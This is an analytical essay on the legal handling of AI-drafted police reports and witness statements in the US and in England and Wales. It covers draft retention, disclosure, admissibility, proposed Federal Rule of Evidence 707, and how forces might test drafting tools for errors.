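Nobody seems to have published a count of the Californian departments that follow SB 524. When the law passed, EFF promised to monitor compliance. Police around Fresno were preparing for the law in October 2025, according to KVPR. One large department, San Diego's, was still asking vendors for information in July 2026 (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*).

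Gaps are likely because SB 524 contains no penalty for an agency that ignores it, and Draft One's default settings do not meet it. A Californian department that left the retention option off after 1 January would have broken the law with every AI-assisted report it produced while the option was off, and it could not recover the missing drafts.

A department that keeps drafts can still lose them too early. Axon offers a setting that automatically deletes a draft when the agency deletes the recordings it was based on. This violates SB 524 if the agency keeps reports longer than recordings, and Axon warns such agencies not to use the setting. Axon's records system also deletes the whole AI draft when someone blacks out part of a narrative to partly seal a record, unless somebody downloads the draft first.

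An auditor could check whether a department keeps its drafts by looking for a saved draft behind each signed acknowledgement that Draft One logs. If a department has 1,000 signed reports but drafts for only 930 of them, it has to account for the other 70. This check would miss officers who used an unapproved chatbot.

### Handing drafts to the defence in the United States

Keeping a draft helps a defendant only if the defence receives it. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must give the defence any evidence that is favourable to the defendant and material to guilt or punishment. Later decisions extended this duty to evidence that undermines a prosecution witness, and to evidence that only the police hold.

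An AI draft could fall under *Brady*. Reed's change from "toward" to "into" might help Lee argue that the search was unlawful. A draft full of invented details that Reed never corrected would cast doubt on the rest of the report. Prosecutors can't hand over a draft they don't know about, so the Policing Project's model law, *Police Disclosure of AI*, would require officers to disclose AI use in their reports.

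*Brady* can't replace a law on keeping drafts, because it gives much weaker protection against the loss of evidence whose value nobody has yet recognised. It also does little for many defendants who plead guilty. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that, before a plea deal, the Constitution does not require prosecutors to hand over evidence that merely undermines a witness. According to Ferguson, more than 95% of criminal cases rely on plea bargaining.

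Under the Jencks Act, once a prosecution witness has testified in a federal trial, the defence can demand any earlier statement the government holds from that witness on the same subject. A "statement" includes a document the witness wrote, signed or otherwise approved, and a substantially word-for-word record, made at the time, of what the witness said.

Under this definition, an AI draft is the officer's statement if the officer signs it unchanged, but probably isn't if the officer never approved it. A transcript of the officer describing the scene aloud may also qualify, as may typed notes if the software kept them. Draft One therefore destroys what may be the officer's own earliest account when it discards the notes, even though the new option saves the AI draft.

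Under California's rule, a draft is not the officer's statement. A prosecutor might therefore argue that the state's rules on witness statements don't cover the draft, but would still have to hand over any evidence in it that is favourable to the defence. Ferguson notes that it is still unsettled whether the defence is also entitled to the audit logs.

### Unused material in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales already have a general duty under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 to keep material that may be relevant to an investigation. The Act's code of practice specifically includes draft witness statements whose content differs from the final version. If a language model drafts Anna's statement and she corrects it, the police should therefore keep the draft under the existing rules, and no new law on AI is needed.

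Unused material is material that the prosecution doesn't rely on. The police list it on a schedule, and the prosecutor must hand over anything that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution or helping the defence. This statutory duty begins when the defendant pleads not guilty in a magistrates' court or the case goes to the Crown Court. A defendant who pleads guilty at the first hearing may never see the schedule.

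Calder and colleagues find no consensus on whether police must record, store and list the prompts, metadata and intermediate versions produced when they use the software. They liken a chatbot conversation to a draft, since a court may ask whether the finished statement tells the witness's story or the officer's.

When Hertfordshire police trialled ADA, the tool that drafts witness statements, their evaluators, whom Calder and colleagues quote, reported a need "to disclose all versions of the transcript and statement" that officers produced. This added to the work of the police disclosure officer, who manages the schedule, and of the Crown Prosecution Service, while the Crown Court already has a record backlog. Neither paper gives the number of extra hours.

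Police in Essex were not keeping AI drafts in their tests of Draft One, and according to Axon's guide, the new retention option is available only to American agencies. An arrest statement is a witness statement by an officer, so the code's rule on differing drafts would apply as soon as Essex used the tool in live cases. Until Axon extends the option, the force would have to save each draft by hand before anyone edits it.

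### Cost, privacy and honest witnesses

Drafts need little storage, so the main burden of keeping them is staff time. An 800-word draft takes up about 5 kilobytes, so 100,000 of them need roughly 500 megabytes, probably less than an hour of body-camera video. But if a disclosure officer needs 15 extra minutes to list and review the versions of each statement, 1,000 statements will take an extra 250 hours. Software that highlights differences between versions would reduce this, and a force should subtract the remaining time from any time it claims the drafting tool saves.

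An Axon executive has argued that nobody requires officers to save every draft they type in a word processor. EFF answers that a typed report has one author, whereas Draft One's text comes first from Axon's software and then from the officer. EFF is right that the first AI draft should be saved. But the word processor comparison is a fair argument against saving every keystroke, since an officer who rewords a sentence four times is usually just trying to write more clearly.

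Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping drafts. A draft can contain a victim's name, a medical condition or an accusation that the officer removed because it was false. Under Axon's rules, such a draft can be kept too long as well as deleted too soon. Drafts that an officer generated without a recording stay in Axon's evidence system indefinitely, and nobody can delete them. An agency should give a draft the same access limits as the report and delete both together, unless they are still needed for a court case.

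The hardest objection to keeping drafts is that a barrister can use a faulty one against an honest witness. Suppose the AI draft of Anna's statement reads "He pushed me and I fell", and she corrects it before signing. The barrister can then suggest that she first told the police she fell. Calder and colleagues add that a long series of versions can make it look as though the police steered the witness.

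Keeping the draft would protect Anna better than deleting it. If the police deleted it, the barrister would still know from the AI-use notice that software had written a version, and the police could not show what Anna had changed. If they keep everything, the prosecutor can play the recording, in which Anna never mentions falling, and use the log to show that the software wrote the sentence before she had read it.

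Police could mark every saved draft as machine-written text that the witness has not approved. Axon already labels its retained drafts as AI-generated. England and Wales could also adopt a version of California's rule, so that an AI draft does not count as a witness's statement until the witness signs it. A barrister could still fairly ask whether reading the draft had changed the witness's memory, and the jury would need to see the draft to judge the answer.

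## Admissibility in court

A judge decides whether a document is admissible, meaning whether the jury may see it, and the jury then decides how much weight to give it. A judge can therefore properly admit a report that turns out to be wrong. A lawyer who objects to a document because a computer wrote it has to say which legal test it fails.

- Authenticity: is the document what the party offering it says it is? A transcript full of errors is authentic if the named software really did produce it from the named recording.
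- Hearsay: is somebody using words from outside the courtroom to prove that those words are true? Courts are wary of this because nobody can cross-examine an absent speaker, but they allow many exceptions.
- Reliability: does the method that produced the document give accurate results?
- Fairness: would the document do the trial more harm than good, perhaps because jurors would overrate it or because the police obtained it improperly?
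- Weight: once the document is in evidence, how much should it count?

In the invented robbery case, these tests raise different problems for each document:

| | Machine transcript of Lee's words | Officer Reed's AI-drafted report | Anna's model-written statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Easy to prove from the file and the log | Easy to prove from Reed's signature | Easy to prove from Anna's signature |
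| Hearsay | Rarely a bar, because prosecutors can use a defendant's own words | A bar to most prosecution use in the United States | No bar in England if the defence agrees to the statement |
| Reliability | Did the software get the words right? | Did the sentence come from Reed or from the model? | Did Anna say it, doubts included? |
| Fairness | Jurors may "hear" what they have just read | The police may not have kept the AI draft | An officer may have led her, or ended the call before she could correct it |
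| Weight | Jurors compare it with the recording | Jurors watch Reed answer questions | Jurors watch Anna answer questions, if she comes to court |

### Authentic but wrong

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party needs only enough proof for a reasonable jury to find an item genuine. These rules bind the federal courts. Most police cases go to state courts, but most states have modelled their rules on the federal ones.

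Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate evidence by describing a process and showing that it "produces an accurate result", which makes reliability part of the test of authenticity. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 to assess the effect of removing the provision. Rule 902(13) is easier to meet because it accepts a written certificate from a qualified person instead of a witness. A vendor could use such a certificate to authenticate a machine transcript in which an interviewee says "I did push her", even though he said "I did not push her".

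Rule 1002 gives Lee better protection. It requires a party who wants to prove what a recording contains to produce the recording, unless it is lost or there is another good excuse, so a prosecutor can't normally replace the audio with a machine transcript. But judges do let jurors read a transcript while they listen. The hearsay rule won't help Lee, because his own words are admissible against him, so his lawyer has to persuade the judge that the transcript is wrong before the jurors read it.

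### Why American juries seldom receive the police report

Rule 803(8) creates a hearsay exception for public records, but in a criminal case the exception does not cover what law enforcement officers observed. Prosecutors must normally call the officer instead of handing the jury the report. The defence, however, can sometimes use the official findings of an investigation against the government.

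The report can still influence the trial through the officer's testimony. An officer who has forgotten something may read a document before or during testimony, put it aside and continue from refreshed memory. Almost any document can be used for this, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Rule 612 lets the other side inspect a document that the officer used on the witness stand, cross-examine the officer about it and show the relevant parts to the jury. If the officer read it before testifying, the other side can do these things only if the judge decides that justice requires it.

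None of this tests whether the document is accurate, so the jury may hear the report's mistake as live testimony from an eyewitness. The right to inspect also covers only what Reed read to refresh his memory, usually the signed report and not the AI draft it was based on.

A rule change may give signed reports more weight as evidence. Minutes of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), the body that proposes changes to the federal rules, gave 1 December 2026 as the expected start date for a new version of Rule 801(d)(1)(A). Under the old version, a jury could treat a witness's earlier contradictory statement as proof of the facts only if the witness had made it under oath in a formal proceeding. The new version removes that requirement for all witnesses who testify. If Reed says "toward" at trial but the signed report says "into", a prosecutor could argue that the jury should believe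 the report. The model's mistake could then count as evidence even though Reed had corrected it from memory.

### An officer who remembers nothing

The hardest case involves an officer who signed an AI draft while the memory was fresh and has since forgotten the event. Suppose American police find Anna's phone under a parked car near where they stopped Lee. Officer Reed's body camera records another officer shouting, "He threw something!" The software writes in the first person by default, so the draft says, "I saw him throw an object under a parked car." Reed signs it that night. At the trial 18 months later, Reed reads the report but still can't remember the event.

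Refreshing Reed's memory has failed, so the prosecutor turns to Rule 803(5), the exception for recorded recollection. It has four requirements:

| Requirement | The prosecutor's argument | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The witness once knew about the matter | Reed was there | Perhaps only the other officer saw the throw |
| The witness can't now recall it well enough to testify fully and accurately | Reed says so | None |
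| The witness made or adopted the record while the matter was fresh | Reed signed within hours | None, because a witness can adopt a text that someone else wrote |
| The record accurately reflects what the witness knew | Reed certified the report and always reads reports before signing | Reed's habit may be the only proof |

If the judge accepts these arguments, the prosecutor can read the sentence to the jury. Only the defence may enter the document itself as an exhibit.

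The Constitution probably doesn't help Lee either. In *United States v. Owens* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a prison officer who had identified his attacker but could no longer remember seeing him. The court held that the defendant had still been able to confront the officer, because the officer took the stand and answered questions. Lee's lawyer could also question Reed, even though Reed would answer "I don't remember" each time.

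The term "adopted" fits when a colleague writes down what a witness says and the witness checks the note. The information comes from the witness, and the colleague can testify about the conversation. With an AI draft, the witness reads an account before giving one. Reed's signature shows that Reed did not object to the sentence, which is weaker evidence than a sentence Reed had composed.

The sentence "I saw him throw an object" most likely comes from memory when an officer writes it, but from the shout on the audio when a model writes it. This difference weakens a prosecutor's possible argument that courts already accept an officer's careful habits as proof that an old handwritten report is accurate, and that an officer who uses software deserves the same trust.

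The prosecutor has to prove each requirement on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), a standard that comes from a 1987 Supreme Court decision. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee now wants to write this standard into the rules, because courts have sometimes treated requirements for admission as affecting only how much weight the evidence deserves.

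A judge should apply that standard to each disputed sentence and require proof that it came from Reed. An account Reed dictated before seeing the draft, an edit Reed made, or video showing the throw from where Reed stood would be enough, but Reed's general habit of reading reports should not be. The version of Draft One that EFF investigated kept no drafts, so with that version Reed could not say which sentences the software wrote. Without better proof, the judge should exclude the sentence, and the prosecutor should call the officer who shouted. The wording of Rule 803(5) does not compel this result, and another judge could reasonably let the jury hear the sentence.

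### The right to confront a witness

The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors can use an absent person's "testimonial" statement, roughly one made to serve as evidence, only if that person is unavailable and the defence has already had a chance to cross-examine them. A police report about a robbery suspect is almost certainly testimonial. If Reed leaves the police and refuses to testify, a supervisor who approved the report can't present it instead. For the same reason, Anna has to testify too if prosecutors want to use her words in Reed's report.

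Prosecutors can't avoid the rule by calling an expert. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert may not tell the jury what an absent laboratory analyst reported, even as the basis for the expert's own opinion. Furman reports that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on the report without revealing it, and that most say no.

The right to confront witnesses applies to people, and courts have mostly refused to treat machines as witnesses. In a 2015 immigration case, a federal appeals court held that a pin placed automatically on a Google Earth map was not hearsay, because no person had made the statement. A prosecutor might use the same reasoning for a machine transcript. The reasoning fits an AI-drafted narrative less well, because the draft recasts what several people said and a person then signs it. A defendant can cross-examine the person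 who signed it, but has no established right to question the model's developers.

### The gap that Rule 707 was meant to close

An expert who relies on software has to satisfy Rule 702, which requires that the evidence help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. If a party calls no expert and has the person who ran the software read out the result, it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies.

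The ACLU told the federal committee that prosecutors already call police officers to testify that they used a tool as they were trained to, although the officers have no idea how it works. An abstract by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), says that no rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

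In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. The rule would apply when a party offers "machine-generated evidence" without an expert and the same content would have to satisfy Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The judge could then admit the evidence only if it meets Rule 702's requirements. The committee reasoned that a party should not avoid a reliability test by leaving out the witness who could be questioned about reliability. Its explanatory note lists the dangers of biased data, results nobody can explain, and using a program for a purpose it wasn't built for.

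The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) summarised 59 comments on the proposal. Three supported it outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought that "machine-generated" would cover emails, dashcam videos and trucking logs. The committee replied that a dashcam records what happens and gives no expert opinion, so the rule would not apply.

The Department of Justice called the rule premature, saying it was supported by only "a handful of anecdotal cases", and argued that existing rules were enough. It also warned that a ruling on a tool could carry over to every later case involving that tool, which would encourage parties to choose carefully where to litigate. This is a valid concern for a product like Draft One, but also a reason to decide the question properly once. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association preferred to wait and see which problems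 arose.

The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers opposed the rule for the opposite reason: it feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, the law professor who first suggested the rule, answered that parties can already do that, and that the rule would add an obstacle where there is none. Roth is right about the current law. But a judge might read a rule on AI evidence offered without an expert as permission to omit one, which is why the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association wanted the text to require an expert.

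The New York City Bar Association asked whether courts would consider a language model inherently unreliable because it can answer the same prompt differently each time. Variation alone should not disqualify a model, but a court would need to know how often the varying outputs are wrong about something that matters.

In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule:

| | Published in August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
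|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated evidence" | A product of artificial intelligence |
| Reliability test | Refers to Rule 702 | Writes out the same four requirements |
| Expert witness | Not required by the text | Ordinarily required, with exceptions in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | Not in the text | Reasonable notice required |
| What it leaves out | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts so well established that a court needs no proof |

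Under the new explanatory note, judges would consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. The note also mentions whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system. If the rule applied to it, a drafting tool that discards an officer's notes would do badly on these points.

### Would Rule 707 apply to a signed report?

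Rule 707 would not apply to most AI-drafted reports. "He reached into his waistband" is an observation any eyewitness could give, so Rule 702 would not apply if Reed said it in court, and neither would Rule 707. Reed's signature also makes the draft his own statement, and the prosecutor will normally present it through his testimony. A lawyer could also dispute whether the redraft covers generated prose, because its definition of artificial intelligence refers to systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions but does not mention text.

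The rule would have more effect on outputs that require expertise:

| Output offered without an expert | Would the redraft apply? |
|---|---|
| Reed's signed account of what Reed saw | No |
| Machine transcript of clear speech in English | Probably not, since any listener could write it out |
| Machine transcript of a muffled recording | Arguably, since courts may need a speech expert for this |
| Machine translation of an interview | Probably, since an interpreter has to qualify as an expert |
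| Software's finding that an object in the video is a knife | Arguably, if the image is too poor for an ordinary viewer |

The proposal guards against machine-generated opinions that no human vouches for. It does not address the main problem with AI-drafted police reports, which is that officers may too readily vouch for text that AI wrote.

Bellin's alternative would treat AI output as hearsay, so a witness generally couldn't repeat it in court, just as they generally can't repeat what another person told them outside court. The existing exceptions would separate good evidence from bad. The committee had doubted that hearsay law fits, because it protects people through cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's approach would stop Reed from testifying that "the software says he threw it". It would be less effective against a draft that Reed had signed, because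 the statement would then be Reed's too and the exception for recorded recollection would still be available.

### The status of Rule 707 in December 2026

Rule 707 is not in force, and its chances have worsened. According to Proskauer, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The comment period ended in February 2026. On 7 May the committee decided not to send the redraft out for a second round of comments and to consult technology experts first. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a paper by LCJ, which lobbies on civil procedure, describes a symposium scheduled for October on whether the country needs the rule.

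Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Changes to the federal rules normally take effect on 1 December, so the earliest date would be December 2029. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association calls the rule redundant. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

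The committee is also holding in reserve a separate rule on deepfakes, which are fake recordings or images made with AI. It saw little urgency after only 15 judges in a survey by the courts' research agency reported dealing with the problem. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) says the committee's AI survey included nearly 1,000 judges. The deepfake rule would not catch a hallucination in a police report, because the report is what it appears to be.

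### Agreed statements and unfair evidence in England and Wales

Section 9 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967 lets an English criminal court accept a signed witness statement instead of hearing from the witness if nobody objects in time. The prosecution must first serve a copy on the other parties, and the court can still call the witness.

The main safeguard is therefore the defence lawyer's decision whether to agree the statement. Defence lawyers agree many statements to save witnesses a pointless journey, which is sensible when a witness only confirms the time of a phone call. If a statement about a disputed act carries an AI-use notice, the lawyer should compare that passage with the recording before agreeing, or insist that Anna attend. The lawyer could also agree only part of the statement, accepting everything except the push.

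The defence can ask the court to exclude prosecution evidence under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The court may do so if, considering all the circumstances, including how the police obtained the evidence, admitting it would make the proceedings so unfair that the court ought not to admit it. The section does not apply to defence evidence.

An unintentional error in a model's output will rarely be enough to get evidence excluded. If the recording exists and the witness is in court, a judge will probably let the lawyers ask her about the error and leave the rest to the jury. An application to exclude the evidence is much stronger if the police deleted both the recording and the AI draft, or if an officer told the model to make the evidence sound worse, because the defence then can't establish what the witness said. In a magistrates' court, winning the application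 may achieve less, because the magistrates have already seen the evidence they exclude, as Calder and colleagues point out.

English law treats an officer who has forgotten the events much as American law does. Under section 120 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, an earlier statement can serve as evidence of the facts if the witness made it when the events were fresh and can't reasonably be expected to remember them now. The witness must say that they believe they made the statement and that it is true. An officer who had signed a report could say both. A judge who doubted that the words were ever the officer's own could exclude them under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984.

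An unsigned AI draft of Anna's statement would not be hearsay, because the 2003 Act limits hearsay to statements made by a person. But under section 129, a machine's representation that depends on information from a person is inadmissible unless that information is proved accurate. A prosecutor who wanted to use the draft to prove the push would therefore have to prove the push by other evidence first.

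### Confessions

Section 76 of the 1984 Act has stricter rules for confessions, which the Act defines to include any statement at least partly against the speaker's interests. If the defence claims that the police obtained a confession by oppression, or through something said or done that was likely to make it unreliable, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they did not, even if the confession may be true.

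This could matter if software questioned a suspect. Suppose a chatbot told Lee that his answer was "not in line with the evidence" and he then admitted to the push. His lawyer would argue that the chatbot's message was something "said or done", and the section does not require the speaker to be a police officer. The section does not help with a transcription error, however. If the transcript shows "I did push her" and Lee denies saying it, the dispute is about what he said, and the recording should settle it.

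### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required a party using computer evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission found this burdensome and of little use, because a routine certificate could not show whether a computer had hidden faults. Parliament repealed the section, and the older common-law presumption about mechanical instruments took its place.

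In the Post Office scandal, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches, many of them for theft or false accounting, in cases that relied on a faulty accounting system called Horizon. The defendants had to point to a fault in a system whose records other people held.

The presumption that a computer was working correctly helps little with a language model, even if a court applies it. A breathalyser that shows the wrong figure is broken, but a model that adds "average height and brown hair" to a statement may be running exactly as its developers built it, because it produces likely text, which is sometimes false. Proof that the computer was working therefore does not prove that the sentence is true. A busy court may take one as proof of the other, or the defence may have to find evidence of a fault when the police force holds all the logs.

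In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat evidence produced by software. The ministry asked whether to change the presumption that computers work correctly, and which kinds of evidence a new rule should cover. It suggested excluding material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. That would exclude body-camera audio, but arguably not the machine transcript and AI draft made from it.

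The call closed in April 2025. It did not change the law by itself, and Calder and colleagues (2026) still cite it as a sign that courts and police lack clear guidance on AI. A good reform would put the burden on the party that controls the records. The defence could dispute a specific passage without first finding a software fault, and the prosecution would then have to produce the recording, the AI draft and the log, or withdraw the passage. This would not require the prosecution to prove the soundness of every computer in every case.

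### Very few rulings

Published court decisions on AI-drafted police reports seem to be extremely rare, and there is no body of rulings on whether such a report or its machine transcript is admissible. The best-known judicial comment is Judge Sara Ellis's remark about an immigration agent who used ChatGPT, which takes up two sentences in a footnote to a 223-page opinion (Fortune, 2025). Ellis was assessing whether the agents were believable, which is a question of weight, and did not rule on whether their reports were admissible.

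A witness at a federal hearing on Rule 707 testified that they had searched in January for cases in which a party offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert, and had found none (U.S. Courts, 2026).

Two defence lawyers in Palm Beach County, Florida, use the lack of a record separating the officer's words from the software's to attack officers' credibility, according to Criminal Legal News, which does not report a ruling. In *Digital Parallel Construction*, Resch points defence lawyers to *State v. Puloka*, in which a Washington State trial court excluded AI-enhanced video in 2024 because forensic video experts had not generally accepted the method. The comparison is imperfect because lawyers can question an officer about a sentence, but could not question any witness about the pixels the enhancement software added.

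The lack of rulings on police reports drafted with language models does not show that the reports are accurate. American juries seldom receive a police report as evidence, so prosecutors rarely need a ruling on one. Defence lawyers can't challenge software they don't know about, and trial judges decide many objections aloud without publishing a decision.

### Who can explain the tool to a court?

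Reed can describe using the software and can be asked about each edit, but can't explain why the model wrote a sentence or how often it gets such sentences wrong. The police administrator who manages the software can produce the logs and testify about the settings, such as whether the department had switched off the block on felonies.

An engineer from the vendor knows the hidden instructions and the vendor's own tests. Fair and Just Prosecution notes that vendors keep their algorithms from the police and everyone else in the justice system, so the engineer may be the only witness who has seen them. If the vendor licensed the language model from another company, even the engineer may know little about its inner workings.

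The vendor also has a commercial interest in defending its product. Stanley (2026) argues in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that companies can have incentives to distort what the reports contain, for example by leaving out the use of their own products or making them look good. Axon makes both Tasers and Draft One, so the same company may supply the weapon an officer fires and the software that describes the firing. A judge would need evidence before concluding that a vendor had actually distorted a report, but the possibility is a good reason not to let a vendor's employee be the only expert.

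An independent expert could run the same model many times on the transcript from Reed's camera. If none of 200 drafts contained "I saw him throw an object", the model would probably write that sentence less than 1.5% of the time, because at a rate of 1.5% the chance of it appearing in none of the drafts is only about 5% (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The sentence would then most likely have come from Reed. If 120 drafts contained it, the software could easily have supplied it, though Reed might also have seen the throw. The test works only if the expert has the same version of the model, with the same instructions, settings and notes.

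Questioning the model itself would achieve much less. Roth notes that many AI systems can be "cross-examined" in the limited sense that they answer questions. But a model cannot take an oath and faces no penalty for a false answer, and any explanation it gave would be newly generated text.

Few defendants can pay for an expert. A court could save money by having an independent expert examine a widely used tool once and making the findings available in later cases. Each defendant could still contest how the police used the tool in their own case.

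### Decisions that no trial judge reviews

Rules of evidence mainly protect people who go to trial, and few defendants do. If police produced 1,000 faulty reports that led to prosecutions, and 95% of those cases ended in plea bargains, a trial judge would rule on no more than 50 of the reports. In the Crown Court of England and Wales, about six in ten defendants plead guilty, so the share who go to trial is larger but still a minority.

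Admissibility does affect some of these pleas. A lawyer who can show that a judge would exclude the key statement can get a better offer or have the charge dropped, and English prosecutors are supposed to consider admissibility before charging anyone. But the lawyer has to know about the error before the client decides how to plead. If Lee's lawyer has only the signed statement and a week to advise him, even a strong objection won't help, because the lawyer won't know to raise it.

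Police reports also influence decisions made before trial, including findings of probable cause, pretrial detention and motions to exclude evidence, according to *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*. In the American federal system, the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply when a judge issues a warrant, decides on bail or passes sentence, and they do not apply to most rulings on whether a search was lawful. The choice between "toward" and "into" matters most at a hearing on the lawfulness of the search, where the judge can consider Reed's report even though Rule 803(8) would keep it from the jury.

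A defendant can challenge a warrant after it is issued, but a hallucination that the officer included by mistake is a poor basis for doing so. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must make a substantial showing that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the warrant depended on it. An officer who carelessly missed a false statement generated by the model has done neither, so the warrant stands. A lawyer might establish recklessness if the log showed that the officer signed a 400-word report after ten seconds.

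English bail hearings are informal about evidence, and magistrates can rely on a prosecutor's summary of the case. Hertfordshire's ADA tool once wrote "a known history of violence" into a draft statement. If a language model put that phrase into a prosecutor's summary, the defendant could spend months in custody before a court examined where it came from, and a later acquittal would not undo that detention. For decisions like these, someone has to check the disputed sentence against the recording before the prosecutor or the police send the papers to the court.

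## How to test a tool before and during use

Checking a disputed sentence against the recording protects one defendant, but a police force deciding whether to use a tool in casework also needs to know how often the tool's reports contain such sentences and whether officers would do better without it. In its guidance, the College of Policing (2025), the professional body for police in England and Wales, tells forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much it has already been tested.

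### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

When a vendor advertises a tool as 98% accurate, the figure depends on what the vendor counted, and generated text can be scored in many ways. Developers often use automatic scores that compare a draft with a reference text written by a person. Ogbonna and colleagues discuss three of them. BLEU, used mainly for translations, measures how closely the wording matches the reference. ROUGE, used mainly for summaries, measures how much of the reference the draft captures. BERTScore estimates whether two differently worded texts mean the same thing.

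The simplest form of ROUGE is

recall = (reference words that also appear in the draft) ÷ (words in the reference)

Suppose a careful officer's version of Anna's statement has 200 words, including "He might have pushed me, I'm not sure." A draft that copies everything except "might have" and "I'm not sure" loses five words and scores 97.5%. A draft that keeps all her doubts but rewords the rest is a better statement, yet it might score 60%.

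It is also unclear what a tool's summaries should be compared with. Two experienced officers can summarise the same interview differently and both do it well, so Calder and colleagues say that summaries have no "ground truth" to measure against. Reference summaries written by professionals can also be wrong. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections of medical consultations against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Some notes turned doubt into certainty. For example, "I think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. Anyone who scored software against these notes would mark some of its correct sentences as errors.

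Testers can avoid this problem by using the recording to answer narrower questions, such as whether anybody said a particular sentence, instead of relying on an ideal summary.

A tool's measured error rate depends on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) is a census of errors by three AI products that write medical notes. It found a verified failure in 31.3% of notes. The figure fell to 24.8% after setting aside invented identity details and dates, which a patient's record would normally supply. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who saw only one could easily misjudge the products.

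### Five errors to count

These measures suit police reports and witness statements:

| Measure | What the assessor counts | Example from the robbery |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | A detail that nothing in the recording supports | "I stumbled and fell" |
| Material omission | An important fact in the recording that the report lacks | Anna saw the man only from behind |
| Contradiction | A statement that conflicts with the recording, including events in the wrong order or doubt turned into certainty | "He pushed me" |
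| Wrong speaker | Words attributed to someone who did not say them | The officer's "So you pushed her" appears as Lee's |
| Changed wording of a threat or consent | Any change to the words that made the threat, or gave or refused permission | Lee's "Do I have to?" becomes "Lee agreed to a search" |

Some errors fit two rows, so testers need a written rule for choosing one. Otherwise two teams could read the same reports and publish different totals.

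Each error also needs a grade, which could be material, damaging (able to discredit an honest witness or officer) or minor. Assessors need written definitions with examples, because importance is hard to agree on. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the same medical details without a written standard, the models' agreement was 0.177 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.662 in a test with written criteria, but that test used a different pair of models and more details, so the criteria may not explain the whole improvement.

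Ogbonna and colleagues recommend giving more weight to errors that do more harm. This is right, but a force should also publish the number of errors at each level of severity. If a material error counts for ten points and a minor one for one, a vendor can offset two invented threats by fixing 20 spelling mistakes. For material errors, the most useful figure is the share of signed reports that contain at least one. The assessors should also note which side each error helps, because a tool is worse than its total score indicates if nearly all its errors strengthen the prosecution's case.

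### A fair comparison, step by step

The basic design gives the same recordings to officers working alone and to officers working with the tool.

1. Write down the pass mark before the test starts, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result.
2. Choose recordings from closed cases that the vendor has never had. Include regional accents, shouting, whispering, crying, background noise and several people talking at once. Clean or artificial recordings can hide errors that real ones expose.
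3. Have two people list the important facts in each recording independently, before anyone generates a draft, and settle their differences.
4. Assign two officers at random to each recording. One writes the report alone and the other uses the tool, both under normal time pressure. Every officer should do some reports each way, so that a few good writers don't favour one side.
5. Save the AI draft as well as both finished reports. Comparing the draft with the edited version shows which errors the officer removed and which the officer added.
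6. Remove AI-use notices and differences in layout, then give the finished reports to assessors who don't know how each was written. They compare every report with the recording and the list of facts.
7. Publish the results separately by accent, language and type of incident, with the number of reports in each group.

The assessors should include prosecutors and defence lawyers as well as police. Participants in the workshop that Ogbonna and colleagues describe worried that some evaluators might sabotage a test to protect their jobs. An officer who wants the tool might also judge it too generously. The brief suggests that people from universities, industry and charities set up the test while the police supply the sensitive recordings.

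This design can't show whether a tool makes officers leave out a smell of alcohol or something behind the camera, because an officer who watches a recording was not at the incident. To test this, a force could stage some incidents with actors and send two officers to each, one of whom later uses the tool. The organisers would know what happened, including whatever the cameras missed.

A force should also test the whole sequence of software from the recording to the finished document. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* reports a warning from researchers at Northumbria University that each system in a chain can inherit and compound earlier errors. If transcription, drafting and summarising each independently introduce a material error in 1% of cases, about 3% of the final summaries will be affected, even though separate tests could show that each step avoids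 such errors 99% of the time.

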